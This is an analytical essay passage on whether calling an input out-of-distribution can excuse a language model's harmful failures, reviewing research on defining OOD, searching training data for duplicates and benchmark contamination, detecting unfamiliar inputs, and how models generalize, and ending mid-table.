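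The answer also depends on the space used to draw the hull. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) compressed the activity of networks' last hidden layers into the few dimensions that account for most of it. There, most test items lay inside the hull of the training items. A developer could therefore call the same picture an interpolation or an extrapolation, depending on the layer and compression used. Bonnasse-Gahot still agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that hull membership does not seem to be what matters.

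With text, the choice comes even earlier. Words have no natural coordinates, so someone must first pick a model that converts each prompt into a vector. These vectors commonly have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in the full space nearly every prompt would be outside, including the tenant's request for a letter.

### Unlike any training task

What people usually mean by an unfamiliar input is that the model never learned to do that sort of thing. Making this precise requires a rule $g$ that assigns each input to a group. An input is then outside if its whole group is rare in training:

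$$P(g(X) = g(x)) \leq \epsilon$$

A closely related version uses a measure of likeness $s$ and puts an input outside if even the most similar training item is not similar enough:

$$\max_i s(x, x_i) < \tau$$

For the tissue classifier, $g$ is the hospital on the slide's record. A prompt has no such record, and the same prompt can be inside the distribution under one grouping and outside it under another. Nearly any English prompt fits one of the 24 broad topics that the Olmo team used for web pages, so it counts as inside. If each distinct string is its own group, nearly every long prompt is outside.

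Groupings between these extremes are more realistic but no easier to agree on. Suppose a user asks for a limerick that teaches a child how to take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Limericks, explanations for children and instructions for warfarin are all common on the web, but the combination may never have occurred. With 1,000 subjects, 100 forms of writing and 100 kinds of reader, there are ten million combinations, and documents on the web are concentrated in a few of them. The prompt is inside the distribution if only its parts have to be familiar, but it may be outside if the combination has to be familiar too.

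A formula that writes the training distribution as a weighted sum over domains takes the domains as given, so it does not define how to group text into them. Zhao writes pretraining data this way and concedes that the mixture is usually too opaque for anyone to state exactly which target distributions it covers.

Zhao also proposes that the prompt is only part of what has to match. On this proposal, made in 2026, a test of a language model defines a distribution with three factors:

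$$Q_{eval} = Q_{prompt} \times Q_{format} \times Q_{score}$$

The last factor is the scoring rule. A test might require an exact match with a stored answer, or have a human rater or another language model judge the response. Deployment can differ from the test in any of the three factors. For example, a model might have been trained on thousands of questions about warfarin, all scored by whether it picked the right option from four. A nurse might then ask it a similar question but need it to say when it is unsure, which the earlier scoring did not assess.

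This is a useful correction, because a prompt alone does not determine what counts as a failure. Zhao calls the formula schematic, and it should not be taken literally. Multiplying the factors suggests that they are independent, but in practice the scoring rule depends on the prompt. People don't grade poems by exact match, for example. The proposal also gives developers another way to claim that a case was outside the distribution, based on how the customer judged the answer. That claim is weak when the developer knows what its customers want. For example, a company that sells a model to hospitals can expect nurses to care about more than multiple-choice accuracy.

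### When a detector can learn the boundary

Perhaps nobody needs to write the rule down, if a second program could learn it from the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, studied when this is possible. The detector learns only from in-distribution items. It then faces a mixture in which some share $\pi$ of the items comes from a different distribution that it has never seen:

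$$D = (1-\pi)D_{in} + \pi D_{out}$$

Detection is learnable if some algorithm $A$, given a training sample $S$ of $n$ items, comes as close as one likes to the best available detector as $n$ grows. Formally, for every mixture $D$ in the class under study,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_h R_D(h)\right] \leq \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

where $R_D$ is the expected loss and $h$ ranges over the allowed detectors. In ordinary supervised learning, a guarantee of this kind can hold whatever the distribution is. Fang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee exists for OOD detection. One obstacle is overlap. If the same input could come from either source, the best decision depends on how common it is in each, and the training data contain nothing from one of them.

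Detection can fail even when the two distributions share no inputs. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is not learnable across all such cases, even if any detector is allowed and the sample size needed can differ from case to case. This is because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ways of drawing the boundary.

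Both papers also identify conditions under which detection works. Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection is learnable if every in-distribution input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from every OOD input. Their method accepts only inputs that could not be OOD under any hypothesis consistent with the sample, which here means inputs within $\tau$ of a training item. Detection is also learnable if the distributions do not overlap and at least one of them has a suitably smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on standard benchmarks because the data have properties like these.

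The conditions are hard to meet for prompts. A gap of $\tau$ requires a measure of distance, so the developer still has to choose what counts as similar. Text probably doesn't have such gaps either. A question about taking 500 milligrams of a drug and one about taking 5,000 differ by one zero, and a model might handle one well and the other badly. Fang and colleagues define OOD items as those from classes absent in training, but a general-purpose model has no list of classes. They also prove that, with no overlap, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task if and only if the space of possible inputs is finite. Prompts up to a fixed length form a finite set, but the guarantee only covers what happens as the sample grows without limit. There are $10^{100}$ strings of just 20 tokens, so the guarantee is little help to a developer with $10^{13}$ tokens.

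Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. A developer can still build a detector for a particular contrast, such as prompts in languages left out of the training data.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Even with a perfect boundary, a developer would not know how the model behaves beyond it. Zhao gives a simple proof for prediction. Suppose the training distribution never produces inputs from some region but the deployment distribution does. Two possible tasks could then agree on every training item and require opposite answers in that region. No method that learns only from the training data can be guaranteed to do well on both.

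Reizinger and colleagues make a similar point about language models. The usual measure of how far a model $q$ is from the true distribution $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

A string with $p(x) = 0$ adds nothing to this sum. Two models can therefore both have zero divergence and the same test loss, yet complete prompts that have zero probability in entirely different ways. Reizinger and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because even unlimited data from $p$ would not distinguish the two models.

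Reizinger and colleagues tested this with the toy language of a's and b's. They trained a small model on legal strings, gave it illegal eight-character prompts, and checked whether its completions at least contained equal numbers of a's and b's. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7% of completions did. They then trained two more models with an extra signal that rewarded this rule in one model and worked against it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they followed the rule on illegal prompts at very different rates.

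Real prompts rarely have a probability of exactly zero, but the problem persists when the probability is tiny. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up a billionth of all text, and on those prompts a second model gives each completion the first could produce a thousandth of the probability the first gives it. If the models agree everywhere else, the divergence between them is about $10^{-9} \times \log_2 1000$, or $10^{-8}$ bits, which no realistic test would detect. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealised distribution that has this ability and construct another, arbitrarily close to it, that gives the wrong answer on sufficiently long prompts.

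This both supports and weakens the excuse that a failure was unforeseeable. It supports the claim that a low error rate on held-out text is little evidence of how a model handles rare prompts. But Reizinger and colleagues found out how their models handled prompts that broke the grammar's rules by writing some and running them. They could do this easily because they knew the grammar, but a developer who suspects that a certain kind of prompt is rare in training can also write examples and check the answers.

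### Recombination and the choice of measure

Some critics think the search for a definition is hopeless. They argue, often in online discussions, that language models can combine things that never occurred together in training, as in the limerick about warfarin. Anyone who says that models work only inside their training distribution must then count such combinations as inside. But if "inside" covers everything ever written and everything that one could make by recombining it, at any level of abstraction, it is hard to think of a prompt that lies outside. Saying after a failure that the prompt must have been outside the distribution explains nothing unless one could have said so beforehand.

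The argument is right about the unqualified phrase. Someone who allows unlimited recombination has removed the boundary and so cannot use it to explain failures. But the phrase can still be defined relative to a stated measure of likeness, just as "more than ten kilometres from a hospital" is definite once people agree whether to measure by road or in a straight line. Recombination can itself be part of the measure. For example, a developer could label prompts by subject, form and reader, and count a prompt as inside only if every pair of its labels occurs together at least 100 times in the training data. Two people with the data and the labelling rule would then agree on whether the warfarin limerick is inside.

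The number 100 and the three labels are arbitrary. Grouping the tissue classifier's slides by hospital, rather than by scanner or stain, was also a choice, but it is easy to defend because hospitals differ in ways known to affect accuracy. A measure for prompts would need similar evidence that models fail more often as prompts become less like the training data.

When the measure is chosen matters as much as which measure is chosen. After a failure, a developer can nearly always find a measure that puts the harmful prompt outside the distribution, because the exact string was almost certainly new. The injured person can just as easily find one that puts it inside, by describing the prompt broadly enough. If the developer publishes the measure and the threshold before release, neither side can choose them to suit its case.

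## Can anyone tell whether a given input was covered in training?

Coverage is the extent to which the training data contain items similar to a given input, under an agreed measure of similarity. The measure is only useful if someone can apply it to the training data. For the tissue classifier, checking coverage only requires reading the slide's record. Checking is harder for a language model, because it may have learned from billions of documents, and the document from which it learned how to answer a prompt may share hardly any words with that prompt.

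Some researchers search the training data for matching words or content. Others try to detect unfamiliar inputs without the data, using a model's test scores or internal activity. A search can often show that an input was covered, but it is much harder to show that one was not.

### Searching for the same words

When training data are public, anyone can look for an exact string in them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 models. It highlights passages in a model's response that occur word for word in the training data. For one of the models, the data came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. In a test on 98 conversations, the tool took an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

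The tool relies on infini-gram, a search engine whose index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a passage, the tool looks up where the passage would fall in this order. The longest match is always next to that place, because sorting puts texts with the same opening together. Finding the place among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps, each of which halves the part of the list left to search. The index works for prompts as well as responses.

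A hit proves that the string was in the training data, but the string may be only a small part of what matters. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an Olmo model correctly solved a mathematics competition problem, and the tool found one line of its calculation in the training data. That line was the calculation of the number of ways to choose four things from ten, which is 210, and it could occur in the solution to many problems. Liu and colleagues also warn users not to treat a matching document as a cause of the response.

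Failing to find a match proves even less, because small changes in wording can prevent one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of whether OLMoTrace could find the source of code after its variables and functions were renamed. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method's. Each new name split the snippet into shorter pieces, which also appeared in many unrelated documents.

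### Searching for the same content

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of problems from four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming), MuSR (murder mysteries to be solved by reasoning) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). A semantic duplicate is a training item that is worded differently from a test item but equivalent in content. They treat a training item as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

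Their search covered all the data used to fine-tune the Instruct version of Olmo 3 and a random 1% of the pretraining and mid-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. An embedding model converted each chunk of text, and each benchmark problem, into a vector. The researchers then ranked the chunks by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

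$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Similarity alone could not show whether a pair was a duplicate. Among the pairs the researchers examined, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. For MBPP and CodeForces, they therefore took up to 100 close matches per problem from each of five datasets and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the pairs Gemini flagged.

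The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of CodeForces problems, but none for MuSR. The reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to check the first judge. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but when the training item posed a broader problem that included the test problem, it missed 30.4% of pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly accepted and they searched only part of the data.

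This doesn't quite follow, because a single wrong acceptance is enough to make a problem count as covered. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, if errors are independent, a problem with no duplicates would get at least one false hit among 100 candidates 99% of the time. The second model presumably removed many of these errors. The MBPP result also looks solid because 90% of the problems had a duplicate even when the researchers looked only at the closest match in each dataset. For CodeForces, the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs.

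A bigger concern is that the definition may be too broad. In 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of the MBPP ones, the two problems were different but the same algorithm solved both. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The same method solves both once a programmer thinks to count each 0 as plus one and each 1 as minus one. Someone who considers that step the hard part would say the training data did not cover the exercise.

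A duplicate can also contain a wrong solution. For an exercise on the volume of a sphere, the search found a training item that attempts the same calculation in C. It uses the fraction 4/3, which C rounds down to 1 because both numbers are integers, so its answer is a quarter too small. The judge was right to call the pair equivalent, because it was told to compare tasks and ignore solutions. But a developer could hardly use this item to show that its model had learned the correct formula.

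### Why the usual filters miss them

Developers try to remove benchmark problems from their training data, a process called decontamination. Their filters mostly compare strings, and a common rule deletes a training item if it shares a run of 13 tokens with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had found. The best single method, OpenAI's search for shared strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.27% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together removed 10.87% and 0.57%, respectively.

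These percentages understate how well the filters work on raw data. The Olmo team had already filtered out benchmark problems, so the duplicates that are easiest to catch may have been gone before the search began. Even so, a developer who runs a standard filter and finds no match learns very little about whether the content was in the training data.

### Do the duplicates make a difference?

Finding a duplicate matters more if training on it affects the model. To test for an effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and then tested it on the original problems from both halves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the half that had duplicates and then for the other half. A single figure means that neither half had duplicates.

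| Data for fine-tuning | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar items that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The semantic duplicates in the table are new stories with the same clues and culprit for MuSR, and paraphrases for ZebraLogic. Other ways of making duplicates gave much the same result on MuSR, but on ZebraLogic one combination of changes lowered accuracy to about 28%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half the puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

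Fine-tuning helped as much on the murder mysteries that had no duplicate as on those that did, probably because one program generated them all with the same structure. A search for duplicates of a particular mystery could therefore find nothing even though training had prepared the model well for it. Similar items that were not duplicates barely helped, but nothing in the searched data was very close to a MuSR problem, so this was not a strong test of whether similar items help.

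The researchers also tested the model on a related benchmark each time, to see whether its general reasoning or programming had improved. After training on the MuSR duplicates, its accuracy on another set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. That is close to the 24% expected from guessing, so the result is little evidence either way about general ability. After training on the MBPP duplicates, accuracy on HumanEval, another set of programming exercises, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. The MBPP result doesn't fit the overall pattern, which Spiesberger and colleagues describe as "shallow generalization", meaning gains within a benchmark that do not carry over to related ones.

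These experiments used high concentrations of duplicates, so the researchers also tested a more realistic one. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were duplicates of 125 MuSR murder mysteries, four for each, and the rest were ordinary. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than models fine-tuned only on ordinary examples. Part of Olmo 3's gain arose because the comparison model got worse during training. The researchers also had to use the rate estimated for MBPP, since they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched.

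### Has anyone tried a true hold-out?

Spiesberger and colleagues claim that nobody has ever evaluated a language model on a true hold-out, meaning a test set strictly separate from the training data, with the separation verified on open data. This is too broad, because researchers can guarantee separation in small artificial settings, such as a toy language of a's and b's. The claim is more plausible for the benchmarks that developers quote for large models, where verifying separation would require searching all the training data for semantic duplicates.

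MuSR comes closest to an answer, but its finding of no contamination covers only 1% of the pretraining data. Even with a perfect detector, finding no duplicates in a random 1% sample would not rule out, at 95% confidence, nearly 300 duplicates in the full data.

This weakens the second premise of the unforeseeability excuse, that testing lets a developer foresee failures on inputs inside the distribution. The mathematical guarantee for a held-out test assumes that the test items played no part in training. If the training data contain rewordings of them, a high score may not predict performance on new problems of the same general kind. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers might deliberately put every common task into the training data, in which case a model could be useful even if it generalized poorly. Its benchmark scores would still be a poor guide to its performance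 on tasks the developer left out.

### Inferring coverage from test scores

Outsiders cannot search a closed model's training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to work around this for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Their benchmark asks whether a photograph contains a given object, usually a common one. They used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fitted the picture. A picture-name pair counted as out-of-distribution (OOD) if its score was low or if another name fitted better. The objects in these pairs tend to be in the background or in unusual forms. GPT-4o's accuracy was 26% lower on a hard subset, made up of pairs that both models flagged, than on ordinary pairs.

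To check that such pairs were rare in training, Lin and colleagues examined 50 open models with published lists of training data. They built a matching set of pairs from pictures that these models had trained on. If no caption or other annotation of a picture mentioned the object, they counted the pair as absent from training. For 49 of the 50 models, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the pairs were present. They could establish a stricter limit of 2% for only 27 models.

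The check is narrow, because it would count a photograph with an unmentioned handbag in the corner as uncovered even if the model had been trained on a million labelled handbags in other pictures. The 50 models are also not independent cases, since 19 of them belong to the InternVL series.

Lin and colleagues had only the scores for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Both models did worse on the OOD pairs, by amounts similar to the average drop of two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o's drop was about 5 or 6 points larger than that average, within the 7-point tolerance the researchers had derived from the variation among the open models. They concluded that the pairs were OOD for the closed models too.

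This assumes that similar drops in accuracy have similar causes. But a small, half-hidden handbag is hard to see however many handbags a model has learned from, and the pairs had been selected using CLIP and BLIP-2 for being hard to match. Two reference models from one series also can't show how much accuracy would drop for a model trained on such pairs. A developer who argued this way in a dispute would be using the model's failure as evidence that the input was OOD, then using the claim that it was OOD to excuse the failure.

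### Signs of unfamiliarity inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal an unfamiliar input before the model answers. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked for such signs with sparse autoencoders. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector $x$. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild these vectors from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. It computes the strength $z_i$ of each feature and multiplies the strengths by a matrix $D$ to get an approximation, $Dz$. Suresh and colleagues combine two signs of unfamiliarity into what they call an energy score:

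$$F(x) = \frac{\|x - Dz\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is high when the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the vector is large relative to $s$, its median error on the data it was trained on. The second is high when the input activates features that were rarely active in those data, where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ was active.

To test the score, the researchers needed inputs that were certainly OOD, which they note are hard to define for models trained on huge amounts of text. They therefore trained a small model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. They expected the stories to contain no typos, so text with typos would be unfamiliar to the model. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in one of the model's layers than for clean text. With typos in half the words,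 the mean energy score was 568.7, compared with 527.9 for the same text without them.

The energy score gave some indication of what the model had yet to learn. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on text with typos, high-scoring examples improved it slightly more than low-scoring ones. But when 20% of words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for the training data, so a score in the overlapping range could not show which kind of text an input was. Two established measures of unfamiliarity, one based on how uncertain the model's predictions are and the other on distance from typical internal vectors, barely correlated with the energy score on these texts. An input could therefore look unfamiliar on one measure and ordinary on another.

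Suresh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. Adding typos to 5% of the words in multiple-choice questions cut its accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features became active as the number of typos grew. But typos are common on the web, so there is no reason to think that they were missing from the training data of a model trained on web text. The autoencoder for Llama was also trained on chatbot conversations, not on Llama's own training data. The extra features may show that the input was unusual compared with those conversations, or that the model had trouble processing it, but they don't show that Llama's training data lacked similar text.

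### What people could find out about one disputed input

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin asks a chatbot whether she can use a gel for a mouth infection. The chatbot tells her it is safe, but the two drugs interact and she suffers a serious bleed. The developer says her question was outside the training distribution.

If the model is closed, an outsider can establish very little about its training data. The outsider could show that warnings about the interaction were on the public web before the model was trained, which makes it likely but not certain that the data included some of them. The outsider could also rephrase the question to the chatbot to see whether the failure was a fluke. Correct answers would suggest that the model had learned about the interaction, but wrong answers would not show that the warnings were missing, since models can also get familiar things wrong. With an open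 model such as Olmo 3, the outsider could search the training data and might find a warning, which would refute a claim that the data contained nothing on the subject.

The developer of a closed model can do much more. Liu and colleagues note that their method works for any model if the provider has its full training data. The developer could also search that data by content. Spiesberger and colleagues took two days on eight high-end processors to process their 260 gigabytes, nearly all of which came from the 1% sample. At that rate, the full pretraining data would take about two days on 800 such processors, which a large company could afford. The developer can also examine the model's internal activity as it processes the woman's question.

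However, a developer would have an interest in not searching too thoroughly for duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems when they checked the closest match to each, but for about 76% when they checked the 100 closest. A company could truthfully report either figure, and the first would make most of the problems look new.

A court-appointed expert with the same access could decide before searching whether a general warning about warfarin and infection treatments counts as covering the question, or only one that names the gel. The expert could also set in advance how many matches to check, and have pharmacists, rather than a language model, judge the closest ones. An empty result could just mean that the search was poor, so the expert could test the search by rewording some documents known to be in the data and seeing whether it finds the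 originals. If it finds 95 out of 100, an empty result for the woman's question is reasonable evidence that the data contained nothing equivalent.

The expert's finding would depend on the developer having kept complete records. It would show what the data contained, but not why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Researchers have methods for estimating how much a single training item influenced a particular answer, but Liu and colleagues consider the classical approach to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. For example, the expert could report that the data held 40 correct warnings about the gel and three pages calling it safe, but probably not which of them the chatbot's answer came from.

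## Do language models fail because inputs are unlike their training data?

When developers call a harmful input out-of-distribution (OOD), they usually mean that the model failed because it had never learned from anything similar. To test this explanation, a researcher has to know what the model was trained on, vary how much the test inputs differ from that data, and see whether errors increase as the difference grows.

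This question is easiest to test with small models and artificial data, but the results conflict. Some models fail as soon as an input differs from their training data, while others solve harder problems than any they trained on. The evidence on the large models people use is less direct, because their developers keep the training data secret.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They built a collection of letter puzzles called DataAlchemy and trained models from scratch only on these puzzles.

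Each puzzle gives a string of letters, normally four, and instructions for changing it. The instruction F1 replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Given APPL and the instructions F1 F2, a model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer. There are $26^4 = 456{,}976$ four-letter strings. The main model was tiny, with about 68,000 parameters. A response counted as an exact match only if every step and the answer were right.

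The first experiment changed the combination of instructions. One model trained on F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, so its training data included each instruction in each position. It scored 1% when applying F1 twice, compared with 100% for a model trained on that combination. A model trained only on F2 F2 scored 0%.

The errors show that the models carried out the combination they knew. The researchers gave a model trained only on F1 F2 the string HUSP and the instructions F1 F1. It correctly wrote UHFC as the first step, but then applied F2 instead of the second F1 and answered HFCU. Because F1 and F2 have the same effect in either order, a model trained on one order could answer correctly in the other while writing the wrong intermediate step. When the researchers added an instruction that reverses the string, which makes the order matter, models trained on one order scored 0% on the other.

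Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on strings of four letters scored 100% on new tests with four letters and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six. Given five letters, it tended to answer with four. Models trained on puzzles with two instructions also failed on puzzles with one or three. Changes in format, such as inserting a meaningless token into the puzzle, lowered accuracy gradually as the researchers made more of them. These changes did the most harm when they were made among the letters and instructions.

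From these results, Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. They support the conclusion with a theorem. Let $\hat{R}_{train}$ be the average loss on $n$ training items, $R_{test}$ the expected loss on the test distribution, and $B$ the largest possible loss. Let $\Delta$ measure the difference between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no inputs in common. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

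$$R_{test} \leq \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The theorem adds little to the experiments. It only puts an upper bound on the test loss, so it is equally consistent with a model that makes no errors on unfamiliar inputs. When the training and test distributions don't overlap, the bound is at least $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't constrain the loss on the puzzles where the models scored 0%. The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to the training items, which is invalid because the model was fitted to them.

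The experiments are clear, but some of the failures were unavoidable. In one test, the researchers trained a model on the letters A to M and then gave it strings of letters from N to Z. A person asked to replace Q with the letter 13 places later could use the alphabet, but the model had never learned it, and its training data did not show what should replace Q. Similarly, a model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence about whether answers must always have four letters. When the researchers packed the training text to expose the model to more varied lengths, its results at other lengths improved.

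The failure to apply F1 twice is harder to attribute to the training data, which did show what F1 does in both positions. Still, three combinations give a learner little reason to treat the instructions as separate parts. Training on web text exposes a model to millions of instructions in different combinations.

### Solving harder problems than any in training

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander et al., January 2026) reports a contrary result for reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for its final answer, with no feedback on the steps.

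Their theory concerns a simple puzzle. The model receives the links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, in jumbled order, together with a starting point on one of them. It has to name the last point of that chain, and it can do so by following the links one at a time. A puzzle is simple if it starts near the end of its chain. If $Q(i)$ is the probability that a training puzzle starts at the $i$-th point, the share of puzzles that start within $s$ steps of the end is

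$$c = \sum_{i=n-s}^{n-1} Q(i)$$

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if this share is above zero for some fixed $s$, and a further technical condition holds, a simplified one-layer model learns to follow the links. The training time needed to make each step correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$. The model can then follow the links from any starting point, including points further from the end than any in training. But if every training puzzle requires at least some fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

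Early in training, the model sometimes jumps to the other chain by mistake. On a long puzzle, it will almost certainly do this at least once, and it is then about equally likely to finish at the end of either chain. The reward is therefore nearly random and doesn't show which steps were good. A short puzzle often ends before the model jumps, so its reward is informative.

The researchers then tried the idea on a more realistic task, systems of arithmetic equations in which the model must find the value of one variable. They rated each problem's difficulty by how much reasoning it required. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, at difficulty 15. They tested a second model, trained only on worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind, at difficulty 20.

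| Problems used in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at 15 | Model trained only on this task, tested at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the difficulty of the test | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All difficulties up to that of the test | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier problems only (up to 10 and up to 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

In the first row, the reinforcement learning problems came from the same distribution as the test. The models in the last row did far better, even though their hardest reinforcement learning problems were easier than any in the test. If unfamiliar inputs were the main cause of failure, the first row would have the better results.

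Distance from the training data still mattered somewhat, since the models did best when their training included problems as hard as those in the test. Ran-Milo and colleagues also mention that training on only very simple problems does not work. The evidence covers only one kind of mathematical task, though they report the same pattern with a model from Meta's Llama family.

The results may differ from DataAlchemy's because the training problems varied more in length. Zhao and colleagues' models trained on examples of a single length and learned that length as part of the task. Ran-Milo and colleagues' successful models trained on problems of many lengths, which favours a method that works for all of them. The two groups also used different training methods, so isolating the effect of variety would require an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

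A model can still rely on what it learned earlier after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to change a mathematical or logical rule in each of a set of standard problems. Although the problems stated the changed rules, the fine-tuned models tested tended to ignore them and use the ones they had memorised. The paper's examples were chosen to illustrate such failures, so they don't show how often this happens.

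### Do the letter puzzles apply to large models?

The obvious objection to DataAlchemy is that its models are very different from the ones people use. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to show anything about reasoning, which only became practical with much larger models. He also thinks the puzzles test computation rather than reasoning, because applying F1 and then F2 leaves nothing to decide, whereas a real reasoning model tries an approach, detects a problem and tries another. Finally, he objects that the paper never compares the models with people, who also reason badly outside their field.

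In the current version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues address model size by training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and they found the same pattern. They also fine-tuned two larger existing models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both scored 100% on the combinations of instructions they had trained on, but on new combinations of familiar instructions, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on puzzles with two instructions, both scored 0% on puzzles with one, and neither scored above 0.3% on puzzles with three.

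This only partly meets the objection. A model trained only on letter puzzles has learned nothing else, even if it has 3 billion parameters. The two existing models had learned from a great deal of text, but their fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3.1 million examples, more than six times the number of four-letter strings. That much training on one pattern could lead a model to use it everywhere, in which case the fine-tuning caused the failures. Zhao and colleagues did check that the models gave random answers to the puzzles before fine-tuning, but the models had not yet learned what F1 and F2 meant. A fairer test would explain both instructions in plain English to a model not fine-tuned on the puzzles.

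Model size matters when a task is rare. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers added unusual tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models. Larger models learned the rare tasks and smaller ones did not. Because the researchers chose how often each task appeared, this is good evidence that rarity can cause failure. So the same training data can be enough for a larger model but too little for a smaller one. A search of the data could show that a kind of question occurs 50 times, but not whether that is enough for a particular model to learn it.

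### Common and rare tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provided the classic evidence for deployed models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even for mechanical tasks, where probability should not matter. They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

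One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 places are over 100 times more common in Internet text than shifts of 12, because people have long used them to hide spoilers and punchlines. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

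The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four tasks. Probability refers to the answer in the first two tasks, the task itself in the third, and the input in the fourth.

| Task | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shifted message | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
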